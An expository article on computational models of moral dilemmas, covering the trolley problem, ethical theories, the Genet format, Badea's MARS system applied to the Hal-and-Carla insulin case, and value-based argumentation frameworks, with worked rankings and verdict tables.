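# Computational models of moral dilemmas and the search for ethical theories that produce a chosen verdict

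## What it means to look for a moral theory that gives a chosen verdict

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about whether a person may cause one death to prevent several. It is also the stock example in machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give computer systems rules for moral decisions. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he takes will die. In the version that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted and the choice falls to a passer-by standing next to a switch. She can let the trolley run into the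 five or throw the switch so that it kills the one instead.

Before a computer can analyse this story, someone has to turn it into a model. The model lists the options (throw the switch or leave it alone) and the effects of each (one death or five). It also lists the values, meaning whatever counts morally in the case, such as the workers' lives and perhaps a duty not to kill. An ethical theory, which is a general account of what makes acts right, determines which of these values matter and how. A moral paradigm is a theory written out as a particular ranking or weighting of values, and one theory can yield several paradigms. An aggregation rule then combines the considerations, for instance by adding up scores or by letting one value override the rest. This gives a verdict on each option: preferred, permissible, forbidden or undetermined.

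### Four accounts of what makes an act right

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. The right act is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone it affects, so a utilitarian throws the switch on the bare facts of the trolley case. Act utilitarianism applies this test to the single act, while rule utilitarianism applies it to a rule that everybody would follow. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, illustrate the difference with a person who steals food for a starving child. Act utilitarianism may permit the theft, but rule utilitarianism does not because it has a rule against stealing.

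Deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to duties or rules. In Immanuel Kant's version, a person must act only on principles that could hold as a law for everyone, and must never treat another human being merely as a means. Foot's solution to the tram case is also deontological. She holds that negative duties (not to injure) are generally stricter than positive duties (to bring aid). Her driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. She contrasts him with a judge who could save five hostages from a mob by having an innocent man executed. The judge may not do this, because he would be injuring someone in order to bring aid.

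In virtue ethics, the right act is whatever a person with virtues such as justice, courage and temperance would do in the situation. This is hard to write as a formula, and Zhong and colleagues found that implementers interpret it in different ways. Some systems copy the choices of a human expert, and others treat virtues as preferences between values.

The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists invoke, permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good, and if the good is large enough in proportion to the harm. Foot points out that if the man on the side track found a foothold and survived, the driver in her example would not jump down and finish him off with a crowbar. The driver's plan does not include the man's death, whereas the judge's plan requires his victim to die. A model of double effect therefore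 has to include facts about intentions and causes that a utilitarian model can leave out.

### From theory to verdict and back

A computational model of a moral dilemma is usually given a theory and a case, and it returns a verdict. Backward search starts with the verdict and looks for the theories, paradigms or weightings that produce it. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) states this aim explicitly for a system of ranked values.

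One reason to look for a theory that gives a chosen verdict is to check a formalisation. If a program that is supposed to implement utilitarianism leaves the trolley on course for the five, the program is probably wrong, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. A search can also help explain agreement. Two people may agree that the bystander should throw the switch, and the search can show which assumption each of them needs and which they could drop without changing their minds. Finally, a company that makes a care robot has to build some ethical paradigm into it, and may want to know which ones lead to conduct it can accept. Whether a theory becomes more credible by giving the verdict people want is a separate dispute.

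How to search depends on what the searcher may vary. A searcher choosing among a few named theories can try each in turn. If the ranking of values can vary, the searcher can list every ranking when there are few values. Three values have 6 strict rankings, or 13 if ties count, while five have 120, or 541 with ties. If numerical weights can vary, the searcher can solve for the point at which the verdict flips. A weight may also be a credence, the degree of belief between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to an ethical theory. If experts agree on the verdicts in a set of cases, a learning program can search for a principle that fits them.

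Solving for a weight takes very little algebra in the trolley case. Let each death cost 1, and let each killing by the agent cost a further *w*, to express the thought that killing is worse than letting die. For Thomson's bystander:

- throwing the switch costs 1 + *w*
- doing nothing costs 5

In the model, switching is better when *w* is below 4, and inaction is better when *w* is above 4. So anyone who wants the bystander to do nothing must hold that the wrong of killing one person, on top of the death itself, outweighs four deaths. If Foot's driver does nothing, however, he drives into the five and kills them, which carries a total penalty of 5 + 5*w*, against 1 + *w* for steering towards the one. Steering has the lower penalty for every *w* from zero upwards, so giving more weight to the wrong of killing can never make inaction the better choice for him.

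### The theory as a replaceable part

Top-down machine ethics derives the verdict on each case from a stated theory or set of rules. Bottom-up machine ethics trains a system to follow the pattern in examples of human judgment. Hybrid systems combine the two, often by learning logical rules from cases that an expert has already described in terms of duties.

The survey by Zhong and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2025, found that about 70 per cent of the papers that drew on rules or consequences worked top-down, and about 80 per cent of those that drew on datasets or examples worked bottom-up. Consequence-based models were a popular choice, possibly the most popular, because they are easy to modify. The field has no common measure of success, and many researchers invent their own criteria. Nearly half of the top-down papers contained no evaluation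 at all; some only work through a sample dilemma. These counts cover a selection of papers, and the surveyors concede that the sorting involved judgment. Even so, much top-down work evidently rests on little more than a familiar case producing the expected verdict.

The survey also lists the lack of agreement on the best ethical theory among the field's oldest open problems. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, respond by letting the user swap one theory for another. Their technical report describes Genet, a three-layer format for ethical theories. The top layer specifies what any theory has to state. The middle layer holds base theories in that format: utilitarianism, egoism (the right act serves the agent's own interest), Kantianism, and Christian divine command theory (the right act is what God wills, here as set out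 in the Ten Commandments). The bottom layer holds the version that a particular person, family or company adopts.

To fill in the format, a user states on whose behalf the machine reasons, which beings count morally, and how much weight a request keeps when the speaker is drunk or in distress. The theory itself consists of a yes-or-no entry for whether consequences decide the verdict and a list of principles that each mark a kind of act or outcome as good or bad. Utilitarianism and egoism use the same list of five human needs, from physical needs up to self-actualisation, but utilitarianism applies it to everyone and egoism only to the agent. Although philosophers regard the two theories as opposed, their small files can differ by just one word per line.

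Rautenbach and Keet worked through three dilemmas under each base theory. In one, a trolley case, an automatic track system decides on behalf of the railway company. In another, a care robot has to decide whether to bring more alcohol to its owner Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already very drunk. In the third, a smart home has detected a teenager smoking marijuana in a state where the drug is illegal, and it can tell the police, the parents, the smoker or no one.

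| Base theory | Runaway train | Mia's drink | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | switch | refuse | tell the police |
| Egoism | switch | refuse | tell the parents |
| Kantianism | do not switch | serve | tell the police |
| Divine command | do not switch | either | tell the police |

Reading this table backwards, from verdict to theory, is already a search that tries each theory in turn. A designer who wants the train switched can choose utilitarianism or egoism, but only utilitarianism remains if the designer also wants the police informed. No theory in the table supports both switching the train and serving Mia. Theories can also agree on a verdict for unrelated reasons. Utilitarianism supports switching because fewer people die, while egoism, with the company as the agent, supports it because five deaths would make a worse headline than one and hurt profits more.

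Genet is a static format and does no reasoning. Rautenbach and Keet derived the verdicts from arguments they wrote themselves, using premises that are not in the theory file. Some of those premises are open to challenge.

### What can change a verdict

A verdict can change when the paradigm, the encoding or the aggregation rule changes. For example, raising *w* from 3 to 5 changes the paradigm, and the bystander then leaves the switch alone. The encoding is the modeller's choice of which options, facts, causes and values to include in the model and how to score them. The sensitivity of a verdict is how readily it flips when one of these three changes and the other two stay fixed.

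Encoding is the easiest of them to overlook. The Kantian verdict on the runaway train rests on the premise that diverting it treats the lone worker as a mere means. Thomson suggests that perhaps an agent uses one person to save five only if the rescue would have been impossible had that person not existed. If the worker vanished a moment before the decision, the agent could still divert the train and save the five. By this test, diverting the train does not use him, and the argument against switching fails with Kant's principles unchanged. The divine command verdict also depends on encoding. Rautenbach and Keet count only direct killing, but they acknowledge that abstaining could be seen as an indirect form of killing.

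Thomson's larger argument can be set out as a backward search that finds no suitable weight. She adds a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man, against his will, for his organs. As in the bystander's case, acting has a penalty of 1 + *w* and refraining has a penalty of 5. Thomson holds that the bystander may turn the trolley, which requires *w* to be at most 4, and that the surgeon may not operate, which requires *w* to be more than 4. No value of *w* gives both verdicts, so the model is missing a fact. An obvious candidate is that the surgeon needs the young man's body, while the bystander doesn't need the worker. The footbridge case, which Greene sets beside the switch in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*, resembles the surgeon's because the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. If we add a further penalty *m*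 for using a person as a means, the model can give both verdicts. With *w* = 1 and *m* = 5, the penalty is 2 for turning the trolley and 7 for operating, compared with 5 for refraining in either case.

Thomson then changes the case so that the side track loops back to the five, and only the body of the man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. The agent now needs him. If the model adds the penalty *m* for that, turning the trolley gets the same penalty as operating, but she thinks the agent may still turn it. She concludes that the test was too simple. Philosophers have not settled the matter since. Thomson later withdrew her objection to Foot's solution, and the article *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that she was wrong to do so.

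Double effect has its own encoding problem, which Foot illustrates with a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the cave's mouth, the water is rising, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blast him out of the opening and merely foresee his death. If a modeller records the blast and the death as separate events, with only the blast as the means, the doctrine's condition about means no longer rules out the blast. Foot thinks defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how close two events must be before they count as one.

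The aggregation rule can reverse a verdict even when the facts and the order of importance stay the same. Suppose a modeller holds that killing matters more than a death the agent merely allows. If the model adds up the harms, with *w* = 2, the bystander should throw the switch, at 3 against 5. If the model instead compares killings first and uses deaths only to break a tie, she should leave the switch alone, even with a thousand people on the track. Genet contains no rule for such conflicts. In the marijuana case, Rautenbach and Keet supply one in their argument, letting the public's safety outweigh the family's loss of esteem because the public is more numerous. Without a rule, the verdict is undetermined. In their example, an axe murderer asks a Christian where his mother is, and he must either lie or give her up to be killed. A system that uses Genet in its present form can only report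 that his principles conflict.

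## MARS: ranking values in layers and reading off the action

The Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS) provides a procedure that Genet lacks for choosing between actions when moral values conflict. Cosmin Badea of Imperial College London described it in a 2021 preprint and a condensed account published in 2022. The user lists the available actions and the values at stake, sorts the values into layers of importance, and scores every action on every value. MARS compares the scores from the top layer down and returns the actions that no other action beats.

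Badea considers both explicit moral agents, which reason from a moral paradigm in each new situation, and implicit moral agents, which only follow rules of conduct because their designers did the moral reasoning beforehand. A backward search is most obviously useful to designers of implicit agents, who can write the rules from whichever paradigm it finds.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Badea explains the system with a story about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to survive. Carla has some at home, and Hal can take it without her permission or knowledge. He knows she needs insulin too. The story goes back to Jules Coleman's *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and Badea took it from Bench-Capon, whose *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) treats it as a set of arguments that attack one another.

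Hal can take the insulin or leave it. The values are Hal's life, Carla's life and property. In MARS, a value can be anything morally significant, including a consequence, a duty, an intention or a virtue. A modeller therefore expresses an ethical theory partly by choosing which values to include. A purely consequentialist paradigm, for instance, would list only consequences.

Each action then gets a score on each value, which Badea calls its impact coefficient. An action promotes a value if performing it is "in the spirit of" that value, and demotes the value if performing it goes against that spirit. For an action *a* and a value *v*:

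- *i*(*a*, *v*) = 1 if *a* promotes *v*
- *i*(*a*, *v*) = −1 if *a* demotes *v*
- *i*(*a*, *v*) = 0 if *a* does neither

Badea scores taking the insulin as 1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property. He does not print the scores for leaving it, but the totals he gives imply −1, 1 and 1, in the same order. He allows finer scales, such as whole numbers or any number between −1 and 1, but doesn't use them in his worked example.

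The moral paradigm is the ranking of the values. Badea sorts them into layers, or strata, with each value in exactly one layer. A difference in a higher layer outweighs everything below it, however many lower values an action promotes and however strongly it promotes them. This is lexicographic comparison, named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Values can share a layer, so the user does not have to rank every pair.

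Badea describes two versions of Hal. Selfish Hal puts his own life in the top layer, Carla's life in the second and property in the third. Egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer and property below them.

### Three rules for comparing actions

The remaining input is the aggregation rule, which Badea calls the evaluation model. The simplest is the Global Maximum Model, which applies to strict rankings, where no two values share a layer. One action beats another if it scores higher on some value and the two score equally on every more important value. For selfish Hal, the comparison ends at the first value, his own life, where taking the insulin scores 1 and leaving it scores −1, so he takes it.

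This rule fails for egalitarian Hal because taking scores higher on Hal's life, leaving scores higher on Carla's, and no value ranks above either. If we apply the formula anyway, each action beats the other and MARS returns no action.

The Additive Model avoids this by adding up the scores within each layer. If *s*ₖ(*a*) is the sum of *i*(*a*, *v*) over all values *v* in layer *k*, then action *a* beats action *b* when

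- *s*ₖ(*a*) > *s*ₖ(*b*) in some layer *k*, and
- the two actions have equal sums in every layer above *k*.

For egalitarian Hal, taking the insulin gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the top layer and leaving it gives −1 + 1 = 0, so the lives cancel out. The decision then depends on the second layer, which holds the least important value in his paradigm. Taking the insulin scores −1 there and leaving it scores 1, so Hal leaves it and dies.

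The Weighted Additive Model multiplies each score by a weight before adding, so values in the same layer can differ in importance. Suppose egalitarian Hal gives his own life a weight of 1.1 and Carla's a weight of 1. In the top layer, taking the insulin then scores 0.1 and leaving it scores −0.1, so he takes it after all.

Large enough weights can have the same effect as layers. With three values, each scored −1, 0 or 1, a single layer with weights of 9, 3 and 1 gives the same verdicts as a strict ranking, because the two lesser values together can never outweigh a difference in the first. Layers are necessary when the number of lesser values, or the size of their scores, has no limit.

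Badea also sketches some alternative rules. Under one, the chosen action is the one that demotes the fewest values, again starting from the top layer. Under another, an action satisfies a whole layer if it promotes any value in it.

### The thirteen rankings

Badea's paper does not include a backward search, but Hal's three values can be ranked in only 13 ways, so the search can be done by hand. The verdicts in the table are new calculations that apply Badea's Additive Model to each ranking.

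H stands for Hal's life, C for Carla's life and P for property. Brackets group values in the same layer. The first column of verdicts uses Badea's scores. In the second, Carla has insulin to spare, so both actions score 0 on her life. In the third, Carla needs her insulin again, but leaving it scores (−1, 0, 0), on the view that Hal does nothing for Carla's life or property by leaving them as they were.

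| Layers, most important first | Badea's scores | Carla has insulin to spare | Leaving is neutral for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| H > C > P | take | take | take |
| H > P > C | take | take | take |
| H > (C, P) | take | take | take |
| (H, C) > P | leave | take | take |
| (H, P) > C | leave | tie | take |
| (H, C, P) | leave | tie | tie |
| C > H > P | leave | take | leave |
| C > P > H | leave | leave | leave |
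| C > (H, P) | leave | tie | leave |
| P > H > C | leave | leave | leave |
| P > C > H | leave | leave | leave |
| P > (H, C) | leave | leave | leave |
| (C, P) > H | leave | leave | leave |

With Badea's scores, Hal should take the insulin under 3 rankings and leave it under 10. The three that favour taking it all put Hal's life alone in the top layer, so selfish Hal's verdict doesn't depend on how he ranks Carla's life against property. Three other rankings put the two lives in the same layer, and under all of them he should leave the insulin.

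The count of 3 out of 13 does not measure how plausible it is that Hal should take the insulin. Several of the other ten rankings place property above a human life, which few people would defend. Only three rankings put both lives above property, and one of those favours taking the insulin.

Weights give a similar result. If all three values share one layer, with weights *h*, *c* and *p*, taking scores *h* − *c* − *p* and leaving scores the opposite, so taking wins when *h* is greater than *c* + *p*. If the weights are non-negative and must add up to 1, each weighting is a point in a triangle, and taking wins when Hal's life has more than half of the total weight. These weightings fill a triangle with sides half as long, which is a quarter of the area. Like the count of rankings, this fraction describes the space of possible paradigms and is not a probability.

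Layers and weights can be combined. With positive weights, Hal takes the insulin only if his life is in the top layer and outweighs the other values in that layer combined. Six of the 13 rankings put his life in the top layer, and each of them allows some weighting under which he takes the insulin, while the other seven allow none.

Badea says that shared layers are useful when someone is uncertain how to rank the values, but they can hide that uncertainty. Suppose a modeller ranks property last but can't decide whether Hal's life or Carla's should come first. In the table, putting Hal's life first gives "take" and putting Carla's first gives "leave". Putting both lives in the same layer gives a firm "leave", because property then decides. Under the Additive Model, a shared layer means that its values can be traded one for one, which someone unsure of the ranking may not believe.

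### What the scores take for granted

If Carla has insulin to spare, the count changes to 5 for taking, 5 for leaving and 3 ties. In a tie, MARS returns both actions and Hal may do either. If all the values share a layer, taking now wins whenever Hal's life has more weight than property, which is the case in half of all weightings instead of a quarter. Bench-Capon changes the story in a similar way by supposing that Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself.

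A modeller can also search for rankings that give the chosen verdicts in both versions of the case. Suppose the modeller wants Hal to leave the insulin when Carla needs it and to take it when she has plenty. Ten rankings give the first verdict and five give the second, but only (H, C) > P and C > H > P give both. These two rankings put both lives above property and don't put Hal's life above Carla's. Adding the second verdict rules out most of the paradigms that fit the first, because the same ranking has to work in both cases.

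The third column changes only how the modeller classifies leaving Carla's insulin in the cupboard, which could count as promoting her life or merely as not harming it. Badea's test of acting in the spirit of a value seems to permit either reading. On the second, egalitarian Hal's top layer totals 0 for taking and −1 for leaving, so he takes the insulin. Across all the rankings, the count becomes 5 for taking, 7 for leaving and 1 tie. This change doesn't affect the rule that counts only demotions, because leaving demotes only Hal's life on either reading. Under that rule, egalitarian Hal leaves the insulin in both cases.

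Of the three rankings that put both lives above property, one gives a verdict for taking the insulin under Badea's scores, two do under the neutral reading, and all three do in the version with insulin to spare. Someone could therefore hold the same moral view and get a different verdict depending on the modeller.

The result also depends on which actions are listed. In Bench-Capon's version Hal might owe Carla compensation, so a natural third action is for him to take the insulin and replace it before she needs it. We can score this (1, 1, −1), because Carla keeps her supply but Hal has still entered her house and used her property. The new action scores the same as simply taking the insulin on two values and higher on the third, so simply taking it no longer wins under any ranking. Against leaving, the new action wins under 5 rankings, loses under 5 and ties under 3, the same counts as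 when Carla has insulin to spare.

The modeller also has to decide where one value ends and the next begins. In the trolley case, suppose the modeller lists "the lives of the five" and "the life of the one" as two values in the top layer, with a duty not to kill below them. Throwing the switch promotes the first value and demotes the second, while doing nothing has the reverse effect, so the top layer is a tie. The duty not to kill then decides against the switch. If the modeller instead lists each worker's life as a separate value, throwing the switch scores 5 − 1 = 4 in the top layer and doing nothing scores −4. The verdict changes to throwing the switch, although the facts and the respect for human life are the same. A finer scale would help by letting the modeller score the five lives as 5, but the modeller has to notice the problem first.

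Badea's scores also simplify Hal's case by treating the effects on Hal and Carla as equal and opposite. Hal is in immediate danger without insulin, while Carla comes to harm only if she runs short before she can get more. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) gave the same story to a planning program that works with probabilities and also ranks moral theories in layers.

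In the simplest version, Hal's regular insulin arrives in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If he takes Carla's insulin, he has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, but Carla has a 25 per cent chance of dying.

MARS could use these figures too, since Badea allows scores between −1 and 1. Taking the insulin could score 0.59 on Hal's life, because it raises his chance of survival from 0.16 to 0.75, and −0.25 on Carla's. Leaving it could score 0 on both. Egalitarian Hal's top layer would then total 0.34 for taking and 0 for leaving, so he would take the insulin, and property wouldn't affect his decision. His original verdict depended on an exact tie between the two lives, which almost any attempt to measure the two dangers would break.

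Kolker and colleagues reached the same verdict with a different aggregation rule. Their experiments use a longer version of the story, divided into ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be caught on the way or may leave money for Carla. For each plan, the program checks every possible outcome to see whether a moral theory gives grounds to regret the plan. It does if another plan was foreseeably better and could have led to a better result. The program weights each of these objections by the probability of the outcome and picks the plan with the lowest total.

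When the two lives had equal rank, the program chose for Hal to steal the insulin, with a total of 0.109. It also chose stealing when Hal's life ranked first, but chose waiting at home when Carla's did. Adding an absolute rule against theft, at the same rank as the two lives, raised the total to 0.237, but the program still chose stealing.

The two systems therefore agree when one life ranks above the other and disagree when the lives are equal. Kolker and colleagues say stealing matches intuition in the equal case because Hal's life is at greater risk. That seems right on their figures, and it also means the word "egalitarian" does not determine a verdict until someone decides how to score a risk.

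Probabilities make the drawback of ranking in layers easier to see. If Carla's life comes first, a one-in-a-million risk to her is enough to keep Hal at home, even if he is almost certain to die there. A modeller who uses only −1, 0 and 1 can avoid this by scoring such a small risk as 0. But the modeller must then choose how large a risk has to be to score −1, and the ranking doesn't determine that threshold.

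### Can MARS recreate the results of other systems?

Badea requires a system of this kind to be correct, transparent and flexible. He calls a system correct if it makes the decision we want it to make. He tested this by giving MARS the inputs of earlier systems, as faithfully as he could, and checking whether it preferred the same actions. The earlier work included GenEth, which learns principles from ethicists' verdicts, a system by Dennis and colleagues that puts ethical principles in a strict order, and a book by Pereira and Saptawijaya on moral reasoning in logic programs. He reports that MARS "can be tweaked to recreate the results" if the user selects a suitable evaluation model.

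The paper does not list the cases Badea tried, the settings he used or any failures. He left out many details for lack of space and announced a full account, but there is no sign that it has appeared. Imperial College London's staff page *Cosmin Badea* lists selected papers up to 2025, and the only other item on MARS is a 2017 manuscript with L. Kuhn, still marked as unpublished. Because the list is selective, a fuller account could exist elsewhere. Badea's more recent papers cover other subjects, including moral AI for antimicrobial prescribing and how interpretable an artificial moral agent needs to be. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023), by Seeamber and Badea, cites the condensed paper.

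Even a complete list of matches would be weak evidence that MARS had captured the reasoning of the other systems. If each of two actions scores higher than the other on at least one value, the modeller can make either action win by putting a value that favours it alone in the top layer. Practically every two-way dilemma meets this condition, since a choice is hardly a dilemma if every value favours the same action. If the modeller may pick the ranking after seeing the answer, a match shows that MARS can express that answer, but it could also have expressed the opposite one.

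Badea describes choosing the evaluation model to get the match, which leaves the modeller less freedom than choosing the ranking as well. How much less depends on how completely the earlier systems specify their inputs. A system with a strict order of principles supplies a ranking that MARS can copy directly, but a system that uses logic programs may leave the modeller to decide what the values are and how each action affects them. The Hal case shows how much can depend on those decisions.

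A harder test would be to fix the values, the ranking and the evaluation model on one set of cases and then apply them to new ones. The modeller would also need to score actions consistently, or they could still reach a chosen verdict by adjusting the scores. MARS could fail this test, so passing it would be evidence in its favour. As a small example, ten rankings in the search above give the verdict that Hal should leave the insulin when Carla needs it, but only two of them also give the verdict that he should take it when she has plenty.

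Badea could reply that the objection treats MARS as a theory of right action, when it is closer to a notation. He wants it to be neutral between ethical paradigms, and a notation that could express only some of them would serve that purpose less well. It is also meant to let people trace a decision back to the values and the paradigm behind it. A match with an earlier system would then be a useful check that nothing was lost in translating that system into MARS, but it would not support the verdict.

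This reply is good on transparency. Egalitarian Hal's totals, (0, −1) for taking and (0, 1) for leaving, show that the lives cancelled out and property decided. Someone who objects to letting Hal die for the sake of property rights can find the entries responsible. But the trace starts from the scores and doesn't record why the modeller gave a possible danger to Carla the same size as an urgent danger to Hal. Readers could inspect that decision only if the modeller also wrote down the reasons for each score.

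## Value-based argumentation: is there any ranking of values that accepts a conclusion?

Value-based argumentation builds models from the reasons that MARS does not record. Trevor Bench-Capon, the Liverpool computer scientist whose version of Hal's story Badea borrowed, first described it in 2002 and published a fuller account, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, a year later. He starts from a model that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Bench-Capon also gives each argument a value, the good that it promotes or protects.

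Suppose one person wants to raise income tax because that promotes equality, and another wants to lower it because that rewards enterprise. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still keep their own position, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. Bench-Capon calls a ranking of values an audience, following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the force of an argument depends on the people it is addressed to.

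A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments
- the attacks, each a pair (*x*, *y*) meaning that *x* attacks *y*
- a set of values
- a function *val* that gives each argument one value
- a set of audiences

The attack of *x* on *y* fails for an audience that ranks *val*(*y*) above *val*(*x*) and succeeds otherwise, so an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. An audience is a moral paradigm, and the arguments, attacks and values make up the encoding.

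### Finding what an audience accepts

To find the arguments that an audience accepts, delete the attacks that fail and then apply two rules until every argument has a label:

1. Label an argument IN if every argument that attacks it is OUT. An argument that nothing attacks is IN straight away.
2. Label an argument OUT if at least one argument that attacks it is IN.

The audience accepts the arguments labelled IN. In the tax dispute, the two arguments attack each other. If the audience ranks equality first, the attack on the case for higher taxes fails, so that case is IN and the case for lower taxes is OUT.

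The labelling could stall if arguments attacked each other in a circle. Bench-Capon excludes circles in which every argument has the same value, which he takes as a sign of faulty reasoning. If the audience ranks all the values without ties, any other circle contains an argument that attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle, so the labelling always finishes and gives a single answer.

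An argument is *subjectively accepted* if it is accepted under at least one ranking of the values, and *objectively accepted* if it is accepted under every ranking. Bench-Capon calls it *indefensible* if it is accepted under none. Testing for subjective acceptance is an exact form of backward search, since the searcher fixes the conclusion and asks whether any paradigm produces it. An objectively accepted argument is robust to the choice of paradigm, but its acceptance may still depend on the encoding, because the graph stays the same throughout the search.

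Subjective acceptance is very easy to achieve when no argument with the same value attacks a conclusion, because ranking that conclusion's value first makes every attack on it fail. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* that if every argument has its own value, all arguments are subjectively accepted, and only those that nothing attacks are objectively accepted. A search over rankings is therefore informative only when several arguments share a value.

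### Hal and Carla as a graph

Bench-Capon builds up the dispute over the insulin one argument at a time, using only two values, life and property:

- **A** (life): Hal is justified, because a person may use other people's property to save their own life.
- **B** (property): It is wrong to infringe property rights. This attacks A.
- **C** (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B.
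- **D** (life): Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. This attacks C.
- **E** (property): Poverty is no defence for theft. This attacks D, and A attacks it.
- **F** (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life. This attacks A, and C attacks it, on the view that proper compensation removes the danger.
- **G** (fact): Carla has plenty of insulin. This attacks F.

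Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, since ranking it lower would be wishful thinking. The last row of the table is a new calculation using his rules.

| Arguments in the graph | Accepted if life ranks first | Accepted if property ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

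With only the first three arguments, both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. The legal scholar George Christie, who does not want to insist on payment, adds argument D. Only an audience that ranks property first then accepts C. Both audiences still accept A, whereas in Dung's original model D would defeat C, leaving B to defeat A.

In the third row, an audience accepts that Hal was justified only if it ranks property above life, even though argument A appeals to life. If property ranks first, D's attack on C fails, and C defeats both arguments against Hal. If life ranks first, D defeats C, and F then defeats A. Under MARS, by contrast, Hal took the insulin only when his own life was in the top layer.

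One reason for the difference is that this graph uses a single value for both lives. A new calculation shows that if A and D instead promote Hal's life and F promotes Carla's, four of the six strict rankings accept A. The other two put Carla's life first. This split leaves every argument and attack unchanged, but it changes the condition for accepting A from "property must rank above life" to "Carla's life must not rank first".

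A disputant can also search for a new argument instead of a new ranking. Bench-Capon's 2002 paper assumes that people enter a dispute with a conclusion they want others to accept, and it gives rules for choosing what to add when the current graph doesn't support that conclusion. One rule, for graphs with two values, is that a disputant can make an objectively accepted argument indefensible by attacking it with an unanswered argument of the same value. Argument F does this to A until C answers F. Argument E is meant to defend C against D, but it doesn't help C, because E's attack on D fails if life ranks first and C doesn't need defending if property ranks first.

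The 2002 paper also has its own six-argument graph for Hal and Carla, in which both audiences reject the claim that Hal is justified. The demand for compensation attacks that claim directly instead of defending it, so the claim means that Hal may take the insulin unconditionally. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take it only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, by Dunne and Bench-Capon, uses four arguments, and both audiences accept that Hal can take the insulin because he will otherwise die, while the threat to Carla is only potential. The argument for Hal is therefore indefensible in one of the three papers, subjectively accepted in the largest value-only graph of another, and objectively accepted in the third. Some of this variation comes from different wording, but a search over rankings within any one graph would not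 reveal the variation.

Changing a single attack can change which audiences accept an argument. Dunne and Bench-Capon write that the argument about Carla's danger attacks the argument that Hal can replace the insulin later, but the verdicts they report follow only if the argument from Hal's need makes that attack instead. With the attack as printed, both audiences would accept the argument about replacement, but in the corrected graph only the audience that puts property first accepts it.

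### Six arguments and three values

Kim and colleagues illustrate the search with a city development project. Arguments *a* and *b* concern sustainability (S), *c* and *d* economics (E), and *e* and *f* traffic (T). They leave the arguments' content open and specify only the attacks: *a* attacks *d* and *e*, *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *b*, and *f* attacks *c*.

| Ranking | Accepted arguments |
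|---|---|
| S > E > T | *b*, *c*, *e*, *f* |
| S > T > E | *b*, *d*, *e*, *f* |
| E > S > T | *b*, *c*, *e*, *f* |
| E > T > S | *b*, *c*, *e*, *f* |
| T > S > E | *b*, *d*, *e*, *f* |
| T > E > S | *a*, *d*, *e*, *f* |

Every argument appears in at least one row, so all six are subjectively accepted. Only *e* and *f* appear in every row, so only they are objectively accepted. Nothing attacks *f*. Argument *a* attacks *e*, but *a* is accepted under only one ranking, and the attack fails there because that ranking puts traffic above sustainability.

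Kim and colleagues show how to find the ranking for *a* without trying all six:

1. Argument *b* attacks *a*. Both concern sustainability, so no ranking can make the attack fail, and some other argument has to defeat *b*.
2. Only *d* attacks *b*. For that attack to succeed, economics must rank above sustainability. This also makes *a*'s own attack on *d* fail.
3. Argument *c* attacks *d*, and both concern economics, so another argument has to defeat *c*.
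4. Only *f* attacks *c*. For that attack to succeed, traffic must rank above economics.
5. Nothing attacks *f*, so the search can stop, with the ranking T > E > S.

They call the sequence (*a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, *f*) a certifying path. It also describes a debate in which a proponent puts forward *a*, *d* and *f*, and an opponent replies with *b* and *c*. Argument *a* is based on sustainability, but anyone who wants to win with it has to rank sustainability last.

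### Speed cameras and driver education

In a survey published in 2021, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, apply the framework to British road safety policy. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Cameras and education can both save lives, but cameras intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom, and education strains the budget. A fourth value is compliance with speed limits. If we rank compliance last and assume that drivers slow down when they see cameras and that fewer people then die, the rankings of the other three values give these verdicts:

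- budget > life > freedom: install cameras
- freedom > life > budget: educate drivers
- budget and freedom both above life, in either order: do nothing
- life first: cameras and education tie

These verdicts differ from the survey on one ranking, freedom > budget > life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that a government with this ranking would educate drivers. But budget ranks above life, so by their own rules the objection to the cost defeats the case for education.

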